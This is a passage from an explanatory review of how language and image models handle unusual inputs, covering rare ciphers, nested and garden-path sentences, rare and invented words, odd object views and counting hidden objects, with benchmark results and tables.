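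The answer's own probability mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. This is what you would expect from a model that combines the evidence in the input with its expectations about text:

probability of an answer ∝ fit with the input × how common the answer is

If the correct sentence fits the coded letters three times as well as a similar one, but the similar sentence is ten times as common, the model will give the wrong sentence about three times the probability of the correct one. A model that decodes each letter reliably won't make this mistake, because the wrong sentence will hardly fit the letters.

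In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and the model needed more reasoning for the improbable ones.

Newer models seem to have made further progress, although the newer tests don't compare common and rare versions as directly. GPT-6.2 Astra's almost perfect score on the mathematical and rule-following questions of Humanity's First Exam suggests that a model that can reason at length rarely fails because the rules are unusual. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, some requests changed a classic programming problem so that the textbook solution no longer worked, for example by asking which even-length part of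 a list has the largest sum. On average, the 17 models invented something or fell back on a solution to another problem only 5% of the time, not counting ordinary bugs.

Some rare tasks also depend on rare facts. Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant symptoms.

### Improbable and impossible events

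*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that base models gave to sentences about unlikely and impossible events, such as "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake." In the hardest pairs, the word that made a sentence impossible was related to the topic, as "brake" is to cars, while the corresponding word in the unlikely sentence was not. On these pairs, every model tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Results were similar in English and Mandarin.

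To see whether scale would fix this, they tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 stages of training. On the easier comparisons, such as a parking ticket given by a police officer versus one given by a brake, the models generally improved with training, and the larger ones ended with the best scores. On the hardest pairs, no model rose above chance at any stage, and the larger models, if anything, got worse as training went on. With more training, the models seem to have learned which words tend to occur together on a topic faster than they learned who or what can give a parking ticket.

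The models are small by 2026 standards, and the test used only 154 English pairs. Michaelov and colleagues also measured which sentence a model assigned a higher probability as text. They did not ask it which event could happen. A model might assign "brake" a higher probability as the next word and still answer that question correctly, particularly after further training and with time to reason.

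### Where size has helped

Size has helped most with information in the training text, including rare facts and well-known theorems. It has helped much less with invented packages, which no text identifies as nonexistent, and among the open models tested, larger ones were no better at declining to answer. On rare versions of familiar tasks, the clearest gains came with reasoning, but developers changed size, data and training methods at the same time, so these tests can't separate their effects. The Pythia result is the strongest case here of an error that didn't shrink at all with size, but it applies only to small base models.

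## Does unusual syntax still mislead language models?

Unusual sentences still cause errors, but language models can now mostly handle the classic difficulty, nested clauses, at the depths people write. Whether a model handles an odd sentence depends on what is odd about it. "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over" has a rare structure. "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" has an ordinary structure but rare words. "Where is Paris undefined?" follows a very familiar pattern but makes no sense.

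### Untangling a nested sentence

Anyone who reads the bicycle sentence from left to right has to remember which nouns are still waiting for a verb:

1. "The bicycle" needs a verb, but "that" starts a clause about it, so the bicycle has to wait.
2. "The car" needs a verb too, and another "that" makes it wait as well.
3. "The truck" gets its verb at once. The truck hit the car.
4. "Bumped" goes to the noun that started waiting most recently, so the car bumped the bicycle.
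5. "Fell over" goes to the only noun left, the bicycle.

Each extra level of embedding adds a noun to remember and moves the first noun further from its verb. If you lose track, you can still guess the meaning because you know that trucks hit cars and bicycles fall over.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* introduced the benchmark CenterBench in October 2025 to measure how much models depend on such guesses. It has 360 sentences, 30 plausible and 30 implausible ones at each of six levels of nesting. The implausible sentences have the same structure but describe things doing what they normally wouldn't. In one, a train pedals past an airplane. There are six questions about each noun, 9,720 in all. Easy questions ask who did what, some medium ones ask for a count of the people or things in the sentence, and hard ones ask about chains of cause and effect.

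Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80% of questions correctly at level 1, but only 24–52% at level 6. Plausibility made little difference at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 on, the models did better on plausible sentences, by an average of more than nine points at level 6. The benchmark's much larger headline figure, a gap of 26.8 points for Claude, is the median across 36 combinations of level and question type. Averaged over all question types, Claude's gap was no more than about 13 points at any level.

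Reasoning helped a great deal. These are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at level 6:

| Questions | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Medium | 55.7% | 57.4% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| Hard | 18.0% | 15.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

On easy questions, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences shrank from 38 points to 3. With reasoning, Claude averaged about 77% at level 6, nearly as high as its level 1 score without reasoning. But on medium questions about implausible sentences at level 1, Claude's score fell from 95.0% to 82.5% with reasoning.

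Nesting only partly explains the low scores on hard questions. Without reasoning, Claude answered 44.5% of the hard questions about plausible level 1 sentences correctly, compared with 99.2% of the easy questions about the same sentences. One hard question about "The dog that the mailman startled barked" asks for the consequence of the dog's involvement, and the official answer is "none". A reader who understood the sentence might well answer that the dog barked.

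People also struggled in a pilot with 24 volunteers. Each of the eight sentences had three readers, who answered six questions about it. On the plausible sentences they scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at levels 1 to 4. Each figure comes from 18 answers about a single sentence, so the rise at level 4 is probably due to chance. The pilot is also too small to support the benchmark's claim that plausibility affects people differently from models.

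### Nesting in later tests

Early evidence that language models fail on nested sentences depended heavily on how researchers ran the test. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a 2022 study that tested GPT-2 and another early model, RoBERTa, on whether a verb should be singular or plural. They were almost perfect on short nested sentences but fell below chance when three more words came between a noun and its verb, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." The models received no instructions, although people in such experiments get them. In 2024, Lampinen put two example sentences before each test item. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla then did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version beat them on almost every structure. Both were also much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may explain only part of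 the improvement.

Newer models handle two levels of nesting almost perfectly. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models on seven structures that people find hard. GPT-5 answered 98% of the questions about doubly nested sentences correctly, even at low reasoning effort. People got 32.3%, but they saw the sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and then had five seconds to answer.

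Larger models did better in some families. Llama models with 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters scored 33%, 59%, 62% and 88% on these sentences, while Google's Gemma models showed no clear trend with size.

GPT-5 was asked only about the innermost clause of two-level sentences, so its score doesn't show that it could cope with six levels. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already answered about 85% of CenterBench's easy questions correctly at two levels. But Karlsson found at most three levels in real writing, so a failure at six would affect almost nobody who writes ordinary prose.

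Language models still struggle with very deep nesting in at least one artificial setting. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) tested several models, including the GPT-5 series and DeepSeek-V3.2, on invented grammars with ten levels of nesting. Even with step-by-step reasoning, all the models followed the structure much less consistently when made-up words replaced familiar ones. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can in principle track nesting up to a fixed depth. It is still unclear whether a trained model can handle deeper nesting than it saw in training. Ten levels of invented words are probably unlike any model's training data, so this result is weak evidence of a problem with ordinary syntax.

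### Sentences that invite a wrong reading

Most readers stumble over "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," even though it contains no deep nesting. They first read "the deer" as the object of "hunted," but "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. Linguists call these garden-path sentences.

Amouyal and colleagues tested four types of garden-path sentences. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on them, slightly worse than guessing between yes and no. The researchers also asked about reworded versions without the misleading syntax, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted."

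| Garden-path sentence | Question | GPT-5, low effort | Reworded, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | 45% | 80% | 81% |
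| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | 65% | 98% | 94% |

The official answer to all four questions is "no". On sentences like the one about the deer, GPT-5 did slightly worse without the trap, so the trap can't be the main cause of its errors. The deer sentence doesn't say what the man hunted, but it may well have been that deer, so "yes" is not an absurd answer. Sentences like those about soldiers and chefs are better evidence of trouble with syntax, because removing the trap raised the score by more than 30 points.

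High effort removed most of the errors on all four types. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce errors. The 90-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 33% on garden-path sentences, compared with 60% for the 11-billion-parameter model.

A wrong reading can influence what a model writes next even after the sentence has ruled it out. A transformer that generates text computes its internal representation of each word when it reaches that word, and doesn't revise it later. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," the model has already represented "the deer" as what the man hunted by the time it reaches "ran." It continues to use that representation when it processes later words.

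Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether the abandoned reading of a garden-path sentence still influences 24 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, when they process the next sentence. After a garden-path sentence, the models received the start of an unrelated one, such as "While the nurse washed". Ding then calculated how strongly they predicted that the next noun would be what the nurse washed. To isolate the effect of the abandoned reading, Ding compared sentences with and without a comma, and with verbs that can and can't take an object.

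In the main experiment, the abandoned reading roughly doubled the odds of an object, while a sentence in which the noun really was an object multiplied them by about 2.6. In a second set of sentences, the abandoned reading typically multiplied the odds by about 1.4. The effect almost vanished in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters when Ding replaced the representation of the misread noun with one from a different version of the sentence.

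This is a shift in probabilities, and the model may still answer every question about the sentence correctly. People showed a similar effect in a 2006 experiment, where their continuations contained an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma. The effect appeared in both large and small models, so there is little reason to expect size alone to remove it. Ding also found a version of it for facts, in which an old value still influenced predictions in eight of nine models after a later sentence corrected it.

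### What "let alone" means

Some rare structures depend on a fixed phrase with its own grammar and meaning, such as "let alone". "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. The phrase occurs about three or four times per million tokens in two public collections of training text.

Misra and Mahowald's work on "a beautiful five days" tested only whether models recognised a correct phrase. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on both the form and the meaning of "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". In one test of form, a model had to treat "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" as odd, because "let alone" needs a negative before it.

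For meaning, the researchers compared two follow-up sentences, one saying that lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one and one saying that it is harder. A model with any knowledge of rocks will favour "easier" whatever came before. They therefore subtracted the preference that the model showed when "or" replaced "let alone":

effect = ln [P(easier | let alone) / P(harder | let alone)] − ln [P(easier | or) / P(harder | or)]

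P is the probability the model assigns to each follow-up. An answer counts as correct if the effect is positive, so guessing would score 50%.

Even the smallest models did well on tests of form. Almost every model with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on tests of meaning, while a few with around 400 million scored over 90%. Above that size, larger models generally did better, though with many exceptions. In an analysis of both model size and amount of training text, only size had a statistically significant effect. Models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters failed every test of meaning.

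Scivetti and colleagues also tracked Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, through its training. It learned the form of "let alone" early and the meaning much later. Its progress on the meaning was moderately correlated (0.48) with its knowledge of how physical objects relate to each other. By the end of training, it could usually follow what the phrase implied even when that contradicted common sense. For example, the sentence "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" made it more inclined to expect the tiny rock to be harder to lift.

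Scale clearly helped here, and models began to succeed at a size that is tiny by 2026 standards. A study that tested only small models, or only the grammar of the phrase, would have missed this.

### Rare words in ordinary sentences

Rare words make a sentence less probable, but they usually don't make its grammar harder for a model. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) builds on BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each item is a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

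They generated 67,000 new pairs at each of three levels of word frequency. The common nouns, verbs and adjectives occur about 3 to 300 times per million words. The very rare ones, such as "enterprisers" and "lolled", occur once in every 6 million to 60 million words.

As words became rarer, the log probability per word fell steadily, by 2.58 on average between the most and least frequent groups. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, that makes each word about 13 times less probable. But rare words can lower the log probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences by the same amount, which leaves the grammatical one more probable. For example, if the two sentences have log probabilities of −30 and −33 with common words, and −45 and −48 with rare ones, the difference is 3 in both cases.

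That is roughly what happened:

| Model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% |

Accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. The drop was larger in the bigger Gemma and Qwen models but smaller in the bigger Llama model.

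Memorised word combinations can't explain this stability. White and Arase extracted closely linked pairs of words, such as a verb and its object, and looked them up in a large collection of American English. With very rare words, 86.3% of the pairs never appeared in the collection, compared with 17.7% with common words.

The average drop was small, but accuracy fell much more on some kinds of sentence. On one kind of passive, it fell by 14.1 points. To tell that "Splicers weren't readjusted" is acceptable and "Splicers weren't flounced" isn't, a model has to know that you can readjust something but can't flounce it. Accuracy also fell where a model had to know whether a noun refers to a man, a woman or a thing. But accuracy on contrasts between singular and plural held steady or improved, because an ending such as "-s" marks number even on a word the model has hardly ever seen.

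When the researchers asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, the larger model in each family scored higher overall. The losses on rare words remained, and on some contrasts they grew. Llama 3.1 70B lost 4.5 points on rare words, compared with 2.7 for the 8B model.

Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On the kinds of contrast where models had got worse, the speakers' decisions were correct 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. They couldn't decide on about a third of the very rare pairs, often because they didn't know a word. Even on pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended, the models' accuracy fell by 4.2 points, so unclear sentences account for only part of the decline. The models' errors look more like missing knowledge about particular words than a failure of syntax, which makes them similar to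 errors about rare facts.

Invented words are as rare as an input can be, since no training text contains them. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) used them in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* to test whether models extend the patterns of English to new words. In one experiment, a few sentences showed that a "glempkit" was a container. Models then chose between a sentence about sipping the glempkit, which makes sense if the word stands for the container's contents, and one about chipping an invented substance. Two human judges preferred the first kind of sentence 94% of the time, compared with 85% for Qwen3-32B and 75% for GPT-5.4. Several smaller models were close to chance.

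Models did worse when they had to extend a restriction to new words. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" and "the sleeping cat" but avoid "the asleep cat". GPT-5.4 followed this pattern with real words, putting adjectives like "asleep" before the noun in 22.5% of choices and similar ones like "sleeping" in 95%. It didn't with invented words, choosing "the asneld cat" 75% of the time and "the blelming cat" 65%. People in an earlier experiment put these two kinds of words before the noun 62% and 88% of the time.

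When asked, the models nearly always identified which invented words belonged with "asleep", so they recognised the class but didn't apply its restriction. Bonial and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text contains no direct statement that people avoid "the asleep cat". The test had only 40 items, and it compared the models' choices with phrases that people produced themselves. "The asneld cat" is also a minor mistake. But the models' behaviour differed from people's in kind, and this was true of the largest model tested.

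### When a sentence pattern stands in for its meaning

A common sentence pattern can mislead a model because it is common. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. If most questions of this form in the training data are about geography, the form becomes a clue to the subject and therefore to the answer. Training reinforces the use of this clue because it reduces errors, but the clue can mislead the model when a question has the same form and different content.

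Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model they had trained answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The question is meaningless but has the same sequence of word classes as "Where is Paris located?"

To test the effect under controlled conditions, they gave extra training to OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The examples linked pairs of names, such as a city and its country or a book and its author, and each kind of link always came with its own sentence pattern. The researchers then changed the words or the pattern and checked whether the model still produced the right name:

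| Test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern, original words | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Usual pattern, random words of the same classes | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning in a different pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern from another subject area | 42% | 51% | 40% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where replacing key words with their opposites barely changed the answers, so the models were paying little attention to what those words meant. The nonsense question about Paris is an unusual case, because with random words the models gave the linked name at most a quarter of the time.

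Larger models handled paraphrases better, but size didn't reduce the loss from borrowing another subject's sentence pattern, which was 51, 41 and 54 points for the three models. Larger models won't necessarily develop this problem in normal training. Shaib and colleagues deliberately tied each pattern to one kind of link and kept the wording neutral so that it gave no other hint of the subject. Apart from the names, the pattern was the best clue to which link a sentence was about. The experiment shows that even a model with 13 billion parameters can learn this shortcut. More varied sentence patterns in the training data might prevent it.

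Their evidence from ordinary models is weaker. When GPT-4o judged whether short messages were positive or negative, its accuracy with synonyms was 69% for patterns labelled as familiar and 36% for the others. But the researchers didn't know which patterns GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar for a given message if the model got that message right with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a synonym of it too, so some of the difference would appear even if the model had learned no link between pattern and subject.

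Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but other work suggests that these can also favor a plausible reading over the grammatical one. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gave models a second task while they answered questions about a sentence. With the extra task, GPT-4o and the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini more often misread an implausible sentence as a plausible one. All three models are old by now, and the closest evidence from late 2026 is that models in Humanity's First Exam tend to give the textbook answer to an altered riddle.

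## Can models recognise unusual views and hidden objects?

Models have become far better at naming objects seen from odd angles or in odd places, and larger models and training sets account for much of the improvement. They also handle partly covered objects well. They are worse at working out what is completely hidden, though most of the evidence comes from old models or models that had to answer without reasoning first.

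### Two sets of difficult photographs

In the 2010s, most image models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs covering 1,000 kinds of object. Its photographs usually show an object the right way up, from a typical angle and in a typical place. A model can therefore learn that a chair is something that stands on a floor with its legs pointing down.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had people photograph objects in their own homes. Each person followed random instructions on how to turn the object, where to put it and where to take the picture from. The 50,000 photographs show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The leading models of 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's photographs of those 113 kinds than on ImageNet's photographs.

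Odd poses caused only part of this drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, cropped the photographs to show little besides the object, and accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points. Other things in the room had evidently contributed to the errors. A gap of at least 15 points still remained.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, introduced a test set called ImageNet-A, which contains ordinary, unaltered photographs chosen because a model failed them. For dragonflies, they went through these steps:

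1. They downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a standard model of the time, on ten crops of each photograph. They threw out every photograph that either version got right on any crop, or for which it gave the right answer a probability above 15%. This left 8,925.
3. They limited how often the same confusion could occur, which left 1,452.
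4. They picked 80 clear photographs by hand.

About one photograph in 1,000 passed the selection. The full set contains 7,500 photographs of 200 kinds of object. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, named about 2% of them correctly, although ordinary models score around 90% on normal photographs of the same kinds of object. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students could name about 90% of the difficult photographs.

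Many of the errors suggested that the models relied on the background or texture. For example, they associated leafy branches with a capuchin monkey and, in different pictures, mistook a swimming alligator for a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

### From 2% to 93%

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't expect more data to solve the problem. In their experiments, ten times as much training data raised accuracy by less than 10 points. But *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reported a much larger gain from training on roughly a billion Instagram images. A model trained only on ImageNet scored 10.2% on ImageNet-A, and the largest of the Instagram models scored 61.0%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of model size.

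The best scores since then have come from models in the style of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. These models have one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on billions of captioned web images makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar, and those for mismatched pairs less similar. To name an object, the model compares the picture's list with the list for a short text for each possible answer and picks the closest. Many chatbots that accept pictures process them with an image network of this kind.

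*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) reported 93.2% and 87.0%. Both ImageNet-A scores are slightly above the rough estimate for people. ObjectNet is further from solved than the 113-class scores suggest, since Bolya and colleagues' model got only 79.0% when it had to choose among all 313 classes.

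Zhang and colleagues also trained several models on the same data, which allows a fairly direct test of the effect of model size. The "experts" in the table are extra blocks of parameters, and the model uses only a few of them for each part of a picture.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 billion | 67.5% | 50.6% | 27.8% |
| Small, with experts | 0.5 billion | 72.9% | 57.7% | 40.4% |
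| Large | 0.3 billion | 79.7% | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| Large, with experts | 1.7 billion | 80.7% | 76.5% | 75.4% |

Going from the small model to the large one cut the error rate by 38% on ImageNet, 49% on ObjectNet and 62% on ImageNet-A, so the improvement was greatest on unusual photographs. But the large models also divide each picture into smaller patches, and the finer detail probably helps with difficult photographs. Adding experts to the small model doesn't change the patch size, yet it still raised accuracy by almost 13 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 5 on ImageNet. The same change to the large model added only 3 points.

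A larger model isn't always more accurate. EVA-18B has 17.5 billion parameters, about nine times as many as Bolya and colleagues' largest model, but scores lower on ImageNet-A, at 87.3%. EVA-18B also trained on fewer images and at a lower resolution. Bolya and colleagues tested changes to the training method while keeping the data and the amount of computation fixed. Finishing the training on sharper images added 0.5 points on ImageNet and an average of 1.4 points across six tests, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Randomly cropping, mirroring and recolouring the training images added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

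### Accuracy on the line

There is a simple reason to expect models that do better on ordinary photographs to do better on odd ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on pairs of test sets, one similar to the training data and one that differed from it in some way. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitable scale, the models often fell close to a straight line:

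Φ⁻¹(accuracy on unusual inputs) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary inputs) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a is 1 and b is −1, a model with 84% accuracy on ordinary photographs gets 50% on the unusual ones. A model that improves to 97.7% on ordinary photographs then gets 84% on the unusual ones. Accuracy on the unusual photographs rises without any work aimed at them, but it always stays below accuracy on the ordinary ones.

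The pattern held for several variants of ImageNet, for satellite images and for wildlife photographs. It was much weaker for some other changes, such as tissue samples from a different hospital.

A model that has become more robust should lie above the line, with better results on unusual inputs than its ordinary accuracy predicts. CLIP did so by a wide margin compared with models trained on ImageNet. Even among CLIP's successors, ordinary accuracy only roughly predicts accuracy on unusual inputs. The smallest Perception Encoder and SigLIP2, a Google model of the same size, score 78.4% and 78.2% on ImageNet, but the Perception Encoder leads by 7 points on ImageNet-A and trails by almost 2 on ObjectNet.

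### Had the models already seen such pictures?

The web is full of blurred, tilted and badly framed photographs. A model trained on billions of web images may do well on a test of "unusual" pictures because its training data included many like them. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress this explains.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP's accuracy comes from training images that closely resemble the test images. They removed the most similar images from its training data until the remaining data was no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close resemblance can't fully explain CLIP's performance.

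Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found that familiarity nevertheless matters a great deal. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal or aircraft, appeared in five training sets, and compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. If a concept with 1,000 training images gets 40% and one with 10,000 gets 50%, you would expect 60% to take 100,000, which would be hard to collect for anything rare. But the study counted kinds of object, not views of them, so a chair lying on its back counts as a chair. We therefore can't use these counts to work out how many odd views of a familiar object a model needs.

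Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to avoid the problem by making pictures that are very unlikely to appear on the web. They distorted ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways, at five strengths each. One distortion rebuilds the photograph from tiny unrelated pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and two cover it with stickers or geometric shapes. Models and people sorted the distorted photographs into 16 broad classes, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

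Li and colleagues gave one large model, which had first trained on web images, extra training on 336,000 photographs with these same distortions:

| Distortion | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
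| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. The model averaged 57% on distortions it had almost certainly never seen, so some of what it had learned carried over to them. Seeing examples raised the average to 88%, so most of its earlier errors came from unfamiliarity with the distortions rather than a lack of information in the pictures.

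The best of 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people on every distortion except the strongest version of the vertical lines, where people did better. Picking the best of 58 favours the models somewhat, and the people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. Models and people tended to fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use cues people ignore, such as the background. If so, a model could recognise an object in an unusual picture without having learned much about what the object looks like.

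### Objects turned in every direction

Photographs that people take at home still leave out most views, such as a bus from directly below, but computer graphics can show an object from any side. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) used such images and found that models' accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 points when objects were in unusual poses. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of digital 3D objects, found that CLIP models named an object correctly from at least one of several angles much more often than from a single random angle. The models could therefore often recognise the object but failed because of the view.

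Both tests are old, and newer models would probably do better, but a more recent comparison suggests the problem remains. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether image networks could match the regions of an object across very different views. SigLIP2, whose largest version scores 88.0% on ObjectNet's 113 classes, got substantially worse at extreme angles, while the original CLIP held up better. A model can evidently name an object correctly from an odd angle without keeping track of which part is which.

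Extra training on unusual views helps, and larger models seem to lose less performance on other images as a result. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) trained CLIP models this way and made them much better at recognising objects from odd angles. On pictures that were unusual in other ways, the two smaller models lost 2.6 and 1.4 points, while the largest lost only 0.2. This fits Huang and colleagues' account, in which a larger network has room for a rare task alongside the common ones, although three models are too few to prove it.

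### Partly hidden and completely hidden

To recognise a cup partly hidden behind a book, a model has to match the visible part, perhaps a handle and a rim, to what it knows about cups. The sticker and geometric-shape tests in *LAION-C* require this, and the best model far outperformed the best person on both. If the book hides the cup completely, a model can only infer that the cup is there from other evidence, such as the arrangement of the other cups.

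Suppose 20 cups stand in a regular grid of four rows and five columns, and a black box covers a block of two rows by three columns. You can see 14 cups. To get the right total, you have to:

1. notice that the cups form a grid
2. continue its rows and columns behind the box
3. work out that six positions are covered
4. add 6 to 14.

A model that answers 14 has counted perfectly and skipped the inference. One that answers 19 may have understood the grid and then miscounted.

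Whether 14 is an error depends on the question. Somebody could have removed the six cups before placing the box, and the picture would look the same. The answer 20 is right only if the question specifies that the pattern continues, or if that is a reasonable assumption. If coins are scattered at random, nobody can know how many lie under the box, so a model is right to answer that the number is unknown. The same is true when the box covers the edge of the grid and the space beyond it, because it might hide another row. A fair test has to exclude such cases. Otherwise, ambiguous questions add to the error rate, and a larger model could not remove that part of it.

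### Counting behind a black box

In *CAPTURE*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from 924 photographs of things in regular patterns, such as bottle caps or bread rolls, and 1,250 simple drawings of 5 to 15 dots or squares. Each picture comes in two versions, with and without a black box. The team placed the boxes on the photographs by hand so that enough of the pattern stayed visible, and told the models that the pattern continued behind the box.

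They measured how far off each answer was:

error = |right count − answer| / (right count + answer)

In the grid of cups, answering 14 gives an error of 6/34, or about 18%, and answering 18 gives 2/38, or about 5%. An output without a number counts as a 100% error. The figures below are averages of this error, so an average of 15% doesn't mean that 15% of the answers were wrong.

| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, box | Drawings, no box | Drawings, box |
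|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |

Every model did worse with the box, but much of the error was present without it. For GPT-4o, the box added only 1.4 points to the error on photographs. Three students with no experience of the task had an error of 3.8% on a sample of 100 photographs with boxes and 0.9% on 100 drawings. GPT-4o's errors on the same samples were 14.1% and 8.4%. The students' error was low, so probably few of the pictures were ambiguous.

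The drawings have ten objects on average, about 2.7 of them hidden. A model that perfectly counted only the visible ones would have an error of roughly 16%. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL had lower errors than that, so they must have inferred at least some of the hidden objects. On the photographs where Pothiraj and colleagues could compare them fairly, CountGD, a specialised counting program that can count only visible objects, beat all four models.

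To find out where the errors came from, Pothiraj and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of some or all of the objects as text. GPT-4o's error on photographs with boxes fell from 14.8% to 9.2% when it received the coordinates of all the visible objects, and to 2.9% when it received those of the hidden objects as well. So about half of its error came from seeing and counting the visible objects, and most of the rest came from working out what was behind the box. The other two models in this experiment also improved, though InternVL2 still had an error of 17.5% when it only had to count a list of coordinates.

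Pothiraj and colleagues also had an image generator paint over the box with a prediction of what was behind it. This improved Qwen2-VL by 6.7 points and InternVL2 by 1.8, but made GPT-4o slightly worse. The generator sometimes continued the pattern wrongly.

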